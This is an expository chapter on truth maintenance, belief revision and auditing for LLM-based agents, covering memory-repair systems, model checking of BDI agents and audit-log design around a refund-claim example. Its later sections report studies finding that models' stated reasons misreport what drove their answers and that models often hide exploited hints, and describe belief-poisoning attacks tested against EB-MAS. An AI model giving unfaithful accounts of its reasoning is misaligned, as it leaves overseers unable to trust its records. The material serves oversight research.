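Almeida and Casals propose to "use AGM as specification and pre-AGM as implementation". The AGM postulates would define what counts as a correct revision, and older systems such as the ATMS would carry it out. In one of their schemes, the ATMS treats the old beliefs and the new information as assumptions and finds the largest consistent sets. A selection function then picks the preferred sets, and the agent keeps what those sets have in common.

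For the refund claim, the old assumptions are A, B and W, and the new one is M. The largest consistent sets are {A,B,W} and {B,W,M}. To satisfy Success, the selection function must choose only {B,W,M}, which means rejecting the photo. If it chose both sets, the agent would keep only B and W and remain undecided about the photo and the match. The refund is due either way, so the agent can deal with the claim before settling that dispute.

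Labels can help with contraction too. To stop believing that the refund is due, the agent must give up at least one assumption from each environment in the label. It can give up W alone, or both A and B. This is the same calculation as finding the faulty components in a diagnosis. Giving up W is the smaller change, but it would be a bad choice if the purchase date came from the shop's sales records and A and B were doubtful. The agent still needs a ranking of its assumptions, and Almeida and Casals acknowledge that AGM gives little guidance on where to get one.

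Almeida and Casals call their proposal a design hypothesis. Exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and finding the largest consistent sets in an ATMS is NP-complete, so a large system would need approximations or limits like He and Yu's. Almeida and Casals also found no systematic comparison of these older methods with modern logic solvers, which have been optimised for decades.

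## Truth maintenance over the memory of language model agents

Many language model agents keep a long-term memory of their conclusions so they do not have to reread every old conversation. On Friday the refund agent might store the sentence "Claim c17: item damaged, refund due". On Saturday a clerk notes that the customer's photo was reused, without mentioning the refund. The stored sentence does not mention the photo. When the manager approves the payment on Monday, the agent searches its memory for c17, finds Friday's sentence and pays.

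Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how much such leftover conclusions reduce accuracy. They corrected a fact in the memory of a simulated supply-chain assistant and then asked it 462 questions. It answered 99.6% correctly when they had also removed the conclusion based on the old fact, and 90.7% when they had left that conclusion in place.

### Why the older algorithms do not transfer directly

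The simplest remedy would be to tell the model that a piece of evidence no longer counts and ask again. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tried this on ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models answered perfectly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models were right in 93.1% of cases when this changed the correct answer, but in only 46.7% when the same candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. Many apparently dropped the conclusion along with the reason. A model like this might drop its belief in the damage once the photo no longer counts, even though it still has the courier's report.

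Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points on average across four tasks. Larger current models probably do better, but a shop would still rely on the model to get each case right.

A Doyle-style or de Kleer-style system handles these cases easily if it has the justifications. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of system on 3,600 simulated revisions to a research project's records, and both agreed with the reference answer on every one. The justifications are hard to get from a language model. A program that applies a rule can record the rule and the facts it used, but a language model produces its conclusion from the whole prompt and everything it learned in training, and no such list exists anywhere in the process. The agent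 can ask the model for its grounds, but the reply is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

### Receipts and an audit of them

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) asks for these reports anyway and tests them. In the PolyGraph system, a language model turns documents into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that agents can search as memory. The model extracts claims, merges names that refer to the same thing, and writes summaries of related entries. A rule engine adds facts that follow logically from the others. The model writes a receipt for every item in the same call that creates the item.

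The receipt for an item *a* is a support label, similar to de Kleer's:

L(a) = {S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ}

where each Sᵢ is a set of source statements that, according to the model, is enough by itself to produce *a*. If someone withdraws the statements in D, the item stays as long as at least one Sᵢ shares no member with D. Applying the receipts to a graph of 24,381 items took at most 21 milliseconds and no calls to a model.

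Choudhary built that graph with Claude Sonnet from 300 abstracts on cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had actually been retracted. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of 300 test searches returned at least one item that no longer belonged in the graph. Deleting only the claims extracted directly from the retracted papers, as existing systems usually do, lowered the figure only to 28.0%, because most of the contamination was in items built on those claims.

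Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers sounds safer, but the model's output varies too much from run to run. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, counting everything that appeared in only one of them. Leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. Nobody could pick out the effect of the retractions from a difference that is mostly noise. (With a deterministic program, the comparison would work.)

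The audit therefore tests receipts one at a time:

1. It selects an item whose receipt mentions withdrawn evidence.
2. It shows the model the surviving evidence and its earlier conclusion, and asks whether it would still reach that conclusion.
3. It repeats the question five times. Four or five positive answers mean the item should stay, and at most one means it should go. Anything in between is undecided and does not count.
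4. It compares the verdict with what the receipt predicted.

Choudhary audited both the real retractions and the removal of every statement that used an unsound type of relation. The table gives the share of decided cases in which the receipt matched the audit.

| What the receipt covers | Papers retracted | Relation removed |
|---|---|---|
| A merge of two names | 13 of 19 (68%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
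| A summary, with one list for the whole text | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| A single sentence of a summary | 61 of 61 (100%) | 106 of 121 (88%) |

The single list failed because the prompt asked which facts each sentence rested on, but the cleanup treated every set in the reply as enough to support the entire summary. Suppose a summary of claim c17 has one sentence about the damage and another about the purchase date. The sales record supports only the second sentence, yet it would keep the whole summary in memory after the evidence of damage had failed. All the wrong summary receipts erred in this direction, so the graph kept serving text that was no longer justified.

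When each sentence has its own receipt, the cleanup can delete the sentence about the damage and keep the one about the date. In the tests, this kept 33 of 35 affected summaries, though in shortened form. The new format also cut the average sentence from 16 words to 7, and most sentences rested on a single source statement. Such sentences are easier to get right but may be tedious to read.

The counts for summaries are small. In ten further rounds with randomly chosen retractions, the single-list receipts wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries, while the same error occurred in 18% of 238 merge receipts. Merges also did better than summaries on a graph of US Supreme Court opinions and when Claude Opus built the graph, though the size of the gap varied a lot. Even without the new format, a cleanup that followed the merge receipts and deleted every affected summary cut contaminated searches after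 the retractions to 0.4%, while the searches still found 99.9% of what a perfect cleanup would have returned.

### "The model would still say it"

The audit checks whether the model would still reach a conclusion, not whether the remaining sources support it. A model that learned in training that "MAPK" and "ERK" can name the same enzymes might merge them even if no remaining abstract supports the merge. The receipt would then pass the audit even though its conclusion has no source. That may be acceptable if the aim is the graph the model would have built without the retracted papers, but not if a customer has demanded the erasure of personal data or an auditor wants to know what evidence the shop had.

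Choudhary tried two changes that might have reduced this problem. The first was to use Claude Opus as the judge instead of Sonnet, but Opus agreed with Sonnet on more than 90% of the items. The second was to hide the earlier conclusion, which made the problem worse for merges because the models then approved more of them, apparently relying on how the names looked and what they already knew. Having people compare the items with the sources would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

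The experiment also exposed a simpler risk when the software accidentally stored a usage-limit message as the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds extracted nothing. A check for empty graphs caught the error, which no audit of the model's reasoning would have found.

### Marking memories instead of deleting them

An outdated memory can still be the right answer to a question about the past. If the manager asks why the agent wanted to pay on Friday, the agent needs Friday's belief. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore keep every memory and give it one of four validity states:

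- **Active:** the agent can rely on it now.
- **Needs verification:** something that supports it has changed.
- **Historical only:** the agent should use it mainly for questions about the past.
- **Superseded:** newer evidence has replaced it.

A language model compares new evidence with the stored memories and identifies those the evidence supersedes. An ordinary program then follows the links from the superseded memories, marking the memories they support as "needs verification" and the decisions that used those supported memories as "historical only". In the refund case, "photo genuine" would be superseded, "damaged" would need verification and the decision to pay would be historical. Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI does not check for other support, so "damaged" would lose its active status even with the courier's report on file to support it.

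Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 constructed cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best alternative made 29. Most of the advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without that check, it got 50 of the 100 questions of this kind wrong.

Following the links contributed much less. Without this step, the errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model could see up to five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway. A large memory would be a fairer test. The benchmark's annotations also supplied all the links between old memories, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could find them.

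### Recording the links when they are in view

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent's memory writer records the links itself. The paper's example is an assistant that checks software before publishing it. A library passes verification because the model it uses passes, and that model passes because its signing key is valid. Many conversations later, the user says that someone has revoked the key but does not mention the library. The stored verdict on the library was true when the assistant wrote it, but it depended on the key being valid.

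Tether relies on the fact that an agent reaching a verdict can usually see what the verdict depends on, even if that dependency is far out of view when the key fails. The model that writes the memory adds a field to each verdict, listing the exact versions it rests on. Whenever the agent consults its memory, a program follows these links through the entire store. If anything a verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again.

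The main test used 60 simulated histories and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The table covers objects that looked sound themselves but depended on something that had failed. The last column, however, gives the average number of checks for all objects.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
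| Mem0, an existing memory system | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, an existing memory system | 9% | 0.86 |
| All earlier verdicts discarded after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether was almost as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. A-Mem was fairly safe, mainly because the agent treated its notes as unreliable and repeated most of the checks.

These results depend on users stating the dependencies in the same conversation as the verdict. When the dependencies came up in an earlier conversation, Tether recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing objects. When they came up only afterwards, Tether recorded 66% of the links and the agent published 22.1% of the failing objects. Nearly all the errors came from missing links. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects whose chain was missing a link, compared with 1 of the 370 whose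 chain was complete. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30% of the failing objects even when users stated everything together, because the model failed to record some links and some failures.

Tether also assumes that a verdict needs all of its grounds. That is right for a chain of signatures but too strict for the refund claim, where either the photo or the courier's report is enough. Listing both as grounds for "damaged" would make the agent recheck the damage whenever either failed.

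### An agent that returns after a break

Suppose the refund agent stops work on Friday evening and other agents take over until Monday. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask which of its memories the agent may still act on when it returns. (An unrelated format for recording agents' commitments has the same name.) Reloading everything would bring back the belief in the photo, but starting with an empty memory would make the agent forget that the customer is still waiting for an answer.

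TRACE compares the memory saved at departure with the changes made during the absence. Some changes explicitly replace an old record, and a program can apply these directly. Others only undermine it, as when a new destination makes an earlier train recommendation useless. One step proposes which of these changes might matter, and another judges each against the evidence. TRACE also tests the surviving memories for the agent's authority, the memory's date, its relevance to the task and its recorded source. Finally, it selects enough memories that pass to cover the agent's open obligations, and blocks or resets the return if it cannot.

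In a test with three models, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. Reloading everything and starting afresh each did well on at most one of these two measures. On Memora, a benchmark in which new information explicitly replaces the old, TRACE gave no consistent advantage, so ordinary updating seems to be enough there.

On a benchmark of implicit changes, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of the methods that use less computation, but it used about 2.3 times as many tokens as they did. CUPMem, which revises the memory as each new piece of information arrives, needs much more computation but scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9% in a smaller comparison. Xiong and colleagues warn that every dependency TRACE overlooks lets an outdated memory through. Accuracy also fell from 73.3% to 43.3% between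 the shortest and longest absences they compared.

### Noticing a change and repairing the memory

Withdrawing a conclusion leaves a gap, and the agent may fill it with another wrong answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure the two steps separately. Their test memories contain values that a model derived from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" defined by the number of recent meetings. After a change, the share of affected values that are correct is

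(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is the share of re-derived values that are right, and a is the share of right answers among the missed ones.

A single score doesn't show whether a memory system failed to detect a change or failed to re-derive the values that depended on it. When the person changed what "important" meant, a system that never detected the change had 7.5% of the affected definition-based values right. Another detected nearly every change and had Qwen3.5-9B re-derive the values, and 6.7% were right. All four open-weight models in the study re-derived at most 25% of such values correctly, while an exact program got at least 91%. Having the model write a program for the calculation closed much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% without writing a program, but only when it received every relevant record, which took up to 44,357 tokens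 per value.

The study also found that a memory that monitored only the records the model cited missed 16.9% of the changed values after revisions to the records, and 32.4% after changes of definition. Most of these misses involved records that became relevant later. For example, if the shop keeps a list of customers with three or more claims in 90 days, a new claim can put a customer on the list, but no earlier citation could have mentioned that claim. Unlike Doyle's out-lists, a list of the records a model used cannot make a value depend on something being absent.

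### How complete the links have to be

When the links are correct, Doyle's and de Kleer's methods follow them reliably, as do the simpler programs in Tether and PACMI. But small errors in the links can do a lot of damage. When Kumar and colleagues randomly dropped 5% of the true links from their simulated research records, 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn remained in use. For instance, if the record omits that a refund depends on the purchase date, correcting the date will not affect the refund. Extra links also did harm, because an invented second source of support can keep a false conclusion in use. Adding 10% of such links left 23.4% of the invalid statements in use.

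Chae and colleagues found a more encouraging result when a model chose the links. In their deepest chains of reasoning, the model's links reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong. Random links with the same number and overall accuracy reached only about two thirds of the conclusions that had become wrong.

The model did better because it nearly always kept a certificate, a set of inputs that is enough to force the conclusion. If both the photo and the courier's report show damage, a link to the report alone is a certificate. With only that link recorded, losing the photo requires no repair, and losing the report makes the agent recheck the conclusion. Missing links are therefore harmful only in some places. But the experiment used known rules, and the repair step consulted all of a conclusion's inputs, including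 those the record had left out. On chains of lookups in which every step was necessary, the model could safely omit almost nothing.

Ordinary conversations seldom state the links between memories. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to recover them with a counterfactual question, which asks whether one memory would still hold if another were no longer valid. In one example, a user who was free on Friday afternoon books a flight for that time. The booking doesn't contradict the memory of a planned 3 p.m. meeting, but it makes the meeting impossible. On 50 constructed cases, asking the question reduced the share of wrongly withdrawn memories from 19.0% to 5.2%. But the search for possible links found only 62.5% of the true ones, so the system never asked the question about the rest. The same model both proposed and judged the links, so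 it could make the same mistake twice.

Finding the links is therefore the weak point, but a shop can find some of them without a model. Its claims software already stores which photo and which courier's report belong to c17, so it can record those links itself and use the model only for grounds that came up in conversation.

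## Checking an agent before it runs and auditing it afterwards

If a shop stores which photo and which courier's report belong to claim c17, it can later work out which evidence a payment was based on. It can also find some mistakes before the agent handles any claims, at least in the parts that programmers wrote as plans and rules. Ordinary testing tries a sample of cases, while model checking explores every case that a simplified model of the world allows, looking for one in which the program breaks a stated property.

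### Exploring every run of a BDI program

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes model checking for agents written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language whose plans look much like AgentSpeak's. The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's own program on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take another branch. A check has four steps:

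1. The designer writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. AJPF also has operators for what the agent believes (B), what it intends (I) and which action it last took (A).
2. The designer replaces the outside world with a small program that supplies perceptions at random. For the refund agent, the manager's approval might or might not arrive after each action.
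3. At every random choice, AJPF splits the run and follows each branch until it finds no new states.
4. AJPF compares the runs with the property. If no run breaks it, the property holds for every combination of perceptions that the designer allowed.

The properties must refer to particular facts, so a designer cannot check F1 for every possible amount at once. The usual remedy is abstraction, such as replacing the amount with a yes-or-no fact like over_limit. The proof then holds only if the code that computes this fact is correct, and the check will not detect an error in that code, such as comparing the amount with 2,000 instead of 200.

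The paper's largest example is a program that keeps a satellite in formation and switches a thruster to a spare fuel line if the first line breaks. Its developers had already tested it in simulation and on physical models.

| Failures allowed in the check | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 s |
| One particular thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

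In the last case, AJPF proved that if the satellite always receives a plan when it asks for one, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The researchers also wanted to prove that the satellite recovers from a repairable failure for all three thrusters, but that check grew too large to finish in reasonable time, so they proved recovery for only one. Today's computers are faster than the laptop they used, but each additional yes-or-no perception can double the number of combinations at every step.

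Model checking also exposed gaps that simulation and testing had missed, such as the lack of a plan for a thruster that reports a new fault just after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for such cases. The same method would find the flaw in the plain AgentSpeak refund agent, which can pay a refund after it stops believing that the item is damaged.

AJPF runs these checks before the agent goes into service, so they do not slow it down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can judge whether the designer has checked the right ones. For instance, a shop manager could then notice that a property about payments leaves out vouchers.

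### Proving that an agent respects its norms

Model checking can also cover an agent's choice between breaking one norm and another. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, extends GWENDOLEN into Ethan, a language for unmanned aircraft. An Ethan agent's ordinary plans comply with the rules of the air. If none of them works, the agent requests more from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the rules it risks breaking, and each rule is ranked by how serious a violation would be. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and then compares the lower ranks.

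In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner offers three alternatives:

| Plan | Rules at risk, with their gravity |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right when avoiding an aircraft (2) |
| Make an emergency landing | Stay above 500 feet (2); do not hit objects on the ground (3); do not hit an aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | Do not hit an aircraft (4) |

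The agent turns left. When the other aircraft matches that turn as well, the agent returns to base.

For each rule φ, Dennis and colleagues proved a property of the form

□ (B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

where L lists φ and rules at least as grave. In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan breaks φ, it also believes that every untried plan breaks something in L. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property, with the other aircraft free to appear or disappear at any point.

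These properties alone do not guarantee that the agent makes the best choice. An agent that preferred the emergency landing to returning to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could show that the agent always takes the best option. They call the work preliminary and do not settle how well it would scale.

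A shop that wanted strict compliance with F1 could check a simpler property:

□ ¬B concern(F1)

This means that the agent never selects a plan that it believes F1 forbids.

### Correct decisions from wrong beliefs

Because the property says "believes", such a proof doesn't show that the chosen plan actually complies. Suppose the planner fails to label the plan "pay 340 now" as a violation of F1. The agent selects it, believing that it complies, and the property still holds. The abstract of Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) includes the same qualification, that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher said in a talk that the check establishes "what [the agent] tries to do and why it decided to try".

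A designer can connect beliefs to facts by adding assumptions. In *Practical Verification*, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, the paper assumes that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person could move, the proof would fail, because they might never be in the same square as the robot.

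The equivalent assumption for the refund agent is that it believes an item is damaged only if the item is damaged. The reused photo shows how this assumption can fail. The proof still helps to locate the error. If the shop has proved the payment decision correct for every combination of beliefs and the agent still makes a wrong payment, the shop should first check how the agent acquired its beliefs.

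The norms may also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting values from the people affected does not guarantee that an ethical reasoning system is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. AJPF can prove that an agent follows its ranking of norms, but someone still has to justify the ranking.

A language model that only supplies beliefs fits this method quite well. The designer treats its output as another random perception, and AJPF checks what the agent does both when the model reports damage and when it doesn't. A model that writes new plans is much harder to include, because nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. Ethan's planner was a stand-in with hand-written plans for each scenario, so the proofs cover only those plans.

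### The record of a 200-euro refund

Since no check in advance covers the evidence for every future claim, the shop also needs an audit record. Suppose that on Friday evening the refund agent pays 200 euros on claim c17 and refers the other 140 to the manager. A full record of that decision would look like this:

| Entry | Content | Main supplier | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Claim c17 for 340 euros arrived on Friday at 17:00 | BDI interpreter | What prompted the agent to act? |
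| Beliefs | Damaged: in. Approved: out. Paid so far: 0 | TMS and belief store | What did the agent take to be the case? |
| Norm instances | f1.1 and o1.1, the second due on Sunday at 17:00 | Norm-aware BDI agent | Which norms applied to this claim? |
| Options | Pay 340 now: −1. Wait, then pay: −2. Pay 200 and refer 140: 2 | BDI interpreter | What else could the agent have done? |
| Rule and version | Payment guard, version 7, limit 200; result: allowed | ECA engine | Did the payment pass the rule then in force? |
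| Justifications | Damaged, because the photo is genuine; genuine, because nothing indicates reuse | TMS | Why did the agent believe in the damage? |
| Act | Pay 200 euros on c17, requested at 17:01 | ECA engine | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | The bank confirmed the transfer at 17:02 | ECA engine | Did the money leave the account? |

(The scores are those of the ν-BDI example with a violation weight of 5, and the version number and times are invented.)

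Each mechanism records something the others don't. With only the BDI entries, an auditor could see that the agent preferred the part payment, but not whether the payment passed the guard or reached the customer. With only the ECA entries, the auditor could confirm that 200 euros was within the limit, but could not rule out that the agent paid 200 euros on every claim without considering anything else. Without the justifications, when the shop discovered on Saturday that the photo had been reused, it could not tell which payments had depended on it.

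The justifications also protect the agent and its owner from being judged by what was learned later. On Friday nothing indicated that the customer had reused the photo, so paying was reasonable. An auditor who read only Sunday's beliefs would find "damaged" supported by the courier's report and might conclude that the shop had waited for independent evidence. Each entry therefore needs a time, and later findings should appear as new entries.

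The entries also need shared identifiers. If the planner's log refers to c17 and the bank's message to a transfer number, somebody has to match them by hand. The problem grows when agents delegate work. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that ordinary logs may contain every tool call without showing which authority permitted it. They propose passing identifiers for the original request and each delegation along with the work. Their paper is an architecture proposal and reports no tests.

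### Complete, unaltered, replayable, faithful

Four properties determine how far an auditor can rely on such a record, and each needs a different test.

A record is complete if it contains every relevant act and the entries needed to explain each one. An auditor cannot confirm this from the record alone. For payments, the auditor can compare the record with the bank statement, since every transfer should have a matching entry. Decisions not to act are harder to check. If the agent ignored a claim and logged nothing, only the incoming email shows that O1 applied.

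A record is unaltered if its entries are the ones the program wrote. A common safeguard is to put a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from that point on. The shop can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider. These safeguards don't check whether an entry is true, so if the agent logged a false belief on Friday, they preserve it.

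A record is replayable if an auditor can run the recorded inputs through the same program and get the same decision. Replaying a deterministic guard requires only its inputs and the version of its policy. Replaying a BDI agent also requires the order of events, the plan library at the time and any random choices. For a Doyle-style TMS, the record must include the order in which the reasoner entered its justifications. Event sourcing is one way to keep all this. The program stores every change and reconstructs any past state by applying the changes in sequence. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) cites work by Davies and Esfandiari on event sourcing in Jason.

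A language model's output may differ on a second run, but the shop can store the original output and replay everything after it. The replay would show that damaged(c17) led to the payment, but not whether the model would extract damaged(c17) from the email again.

A record is faithful if the recorded reason is what caused the act. The payment guard computes 0 + 200, compares the result with the limit and releases the payment because the comparison succeeds. If the same step logs those values, the record is faithful by construction. The context conditions of a BDI plan and the justifications in a TMS can work in the same way. Careless programming can still make the record unfaithful, for example if the logging code looks up the limit again after someone has changed it.

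A language model's stated reason has no such guarantee. The model generates both the request to pay and the sentence explaining it, and nothing in the software makes the request depend on the sentence. *TRACE: An Operational Reasoning Schema for Auditable Agentic Commitments* (Chang and Chang, 2026) summarises several studies of this problem. Models' explanations can misreport the factors that produced an answer. Answers can stay the same when researchers cut short or corrupt the written reasoning that supposedly led to them. Models trained to reason at length have mentioned the hints they exploited less than half the time.

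A stated reason may still be accurate, and researchers can test it by changing the supposed cause and asking again, as in Choudhary's audit of receipts. This gives evidence of how the model usually behaves rather than of what happened on Friday.

The shop's log can therefore be complete, unaltered and replayable but still contain the wrong reason. Suppose the model paid c17 because the customer sounded angry, but wrote that the photo showed clear damage. The log preserves that sentence, and replaying the stored output produces the same payment.

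### TRACE: no lasting change without a record

Chang and Chang propose a standard format for records of an agent's reasoning. Under their proposal, an agent may not store a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until it has written a valid record with a verdict. The format is unrelated to the TRACE system for agents that return after a break.

The record has fields for the claim, the type of claim, the evidence, the unstated premises that link the evidence to the claim, the objections, the missing evidence and the verdict. Records of causal claims have further fields, including one for whether the evidence can establish the effect at all. Each record also gives the version of the format and of the policy used to reach the verdict. A program rejects any record that does not fit the format. It never changes a stored record, so corrections are added as linked revisions.

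On Saturday, after the reused photo was discovered, the record for "the item is damaged" might list the photo as defeated evidence and independent confirmation as missing, with the verdict "defer". The payment component would read this and hold the payment. On Sunday the courier's report would produce a revision with the verdict "accept", and Saturday's version would stay in the store.

Chang and Chang let each component that reads a record decide what to do under its own policy, so the verdict alone does not authorise anything. A payment service, for example, can require more evidence than a program that drafts emails. Each component must reject versions it cannot interpret, treat an incomplete record as a reason not to act, and add its own decision to the record.

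One objection is that a language model usually fills in the fields, so the unreliable component audits itself. Chang and Chang reply that the format turns the model's output into a proposal that other programs and people can check. This only partly answers the objection, because a program can check that the evidence field contains the identifier of a real photo, but not that the photo led the model to propose the payment. However, if the payment service decides by reading the record, the record correctly states why the service allowed the payment, though it may still be wrong about why the model proposed it.

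Chang and Chang report no test results. As an illustration, they describe a flood rescue in which a prediction program assigns high confidence to a route, although its own measures show that the situation is unlike its earlier data. The record defers the plan, a drone makes an observation, and the system approves a different branch of the route. They also specify a benchmark to compare their eight-stage procedure for writing records with a single request to a model, but leave the complete evaluation to future work.

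### EB-MAS: propose, verify, commit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, focus on changes of belief and report tests. Their system, EB-MAS, keeps an agent's beliefs in a graph outside the language model. Each belief has a strength, an uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating for the reliability of its source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. They use "belief" to mean a stored commitment that influences later actions, and do not claim that models have beliefs as people do.

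An update goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads a message and proposes a change, with the passages that support it.
2. **Verify.** A program checks the source, date and signature, and traces each piece of evidence to its origin. Two emails with the same photo therefore count as one piece of evidence.
3. **Commit.** The program accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and logs the decision with its grounds.

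The largest permitted change in a belief's strength is

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the belief, r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or emotional language, and η sets the overall scale. Suppose η is 1 and u is 0.2. An urgent email with weak evidence might have Q = 0.5 and r = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.2. If the model proposes raising the strength of "damaged" by 0.6, the program allows only 0.2. A courier's report with Q = 0.9 and r = 0.1 would give a limit of about 0.65, so the whole change could go through. (These values are invented.)

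Small changes could still add up, so EB-MAS also compares a belief's total strength with all the evidence collected for it. Li and colleagues tested this over four rounds of messages, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Some attacks repeated a claim from one source under several names, while others shifted the claim's meaning a little each time.

| Defence | Unsafe updates stored, of 240 | Legitimate updates wrongly blocked, of 219 |
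|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier using data about sources | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without checks on shared origins and total strength | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The full system made no errors, but the fourth row shows that without two of its checks, EB-MAS did no better than the undefended agent. Li and colleagues had matched the attacks and the legitimate updates on their apparent evidence and reliability, so the evidence score could do little to distinguish them. They had also built the attacks around shared origins and gradual accumulation, the features those two checks detect. Since they removed both checks at once, the test does not show how much each contributed.

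The other results are more mixed. In 400 tests with malicious tools, EB-MAS reduced the rate at which the agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. A different model gave unsafe responses to 67.9% of 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. EB-MAS cut this to 8.2% while blocking 2.5% of harmless requests. Using the language model alone to approve or reject updates cut it further, to 3.7%, but blocked a quarter of harmless requests. Another model judged which responses were unsafe, and a second judge agreed with it in only 82% of cases.

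These experiments all measure whether EB-MAS blocks bad updates, but not whether an auditor can use its records to find out what went wrong, even though the updates were made auditable for that purpose. Li and colleagues leave forged evidence and corrupted source registers to later tests. They also warn that scores for how easily a person's beliefs can be influenced threaten mental privacy, and recommend keeping such scores only briefly.

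### Explanations that people can use

A faithful record is of little use to people who cannot follow it, and BDI terms may make it easier to follow. Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, point out that beliefs, desires and intentions closely match the terms in which people usually explain their own reasoning. They quote Emma Norling, who found that this match made it easier to collect and represent knowledge from the experts she was modelling, and to find errors in the program.

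That evidence is about people who build models. A customer or an auditor has a different task, and familiar words can mislead them. "The agent believed the item was damaged" sounds like a considered judgement, but the program may only have copied a field from a form. Adam and Gaudou also acknowledge that BDI agents are complex and that this deters some modellers.

Besides asking people to predict the agent's next act, researchers could give shop staff several records, some with a planted error such as an outdated limit or an unsupported belief, and count how many they find. Asking staff whether the explanation seemed clear would not be enough, because a fluent explanation can seem clear even when it is false.

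People will also need different extracts from the record. The customer might read, "We have paid 200 euros because your photo showed damage. A manager has to approve the remaining 140 euros." The manager needs the norms and the options, and an auditor needs the versions and justifications as well. A simple template can produce such sentences from the entries. If a language model writes them, the shop should keep the link to each entry, since the model could add a plausible reason that is not in the record.

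### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to MCP Blog (2026), the records must cover events relevant to risks and modifications, to monitoring after the system reaches the market, and to monitoring its operation, and Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum retention period of six months.

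These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and the three articles on logging are in those sections.

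The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Leaseurope mentions assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender that built a similar agent to evaluate borrowers would have to comply.

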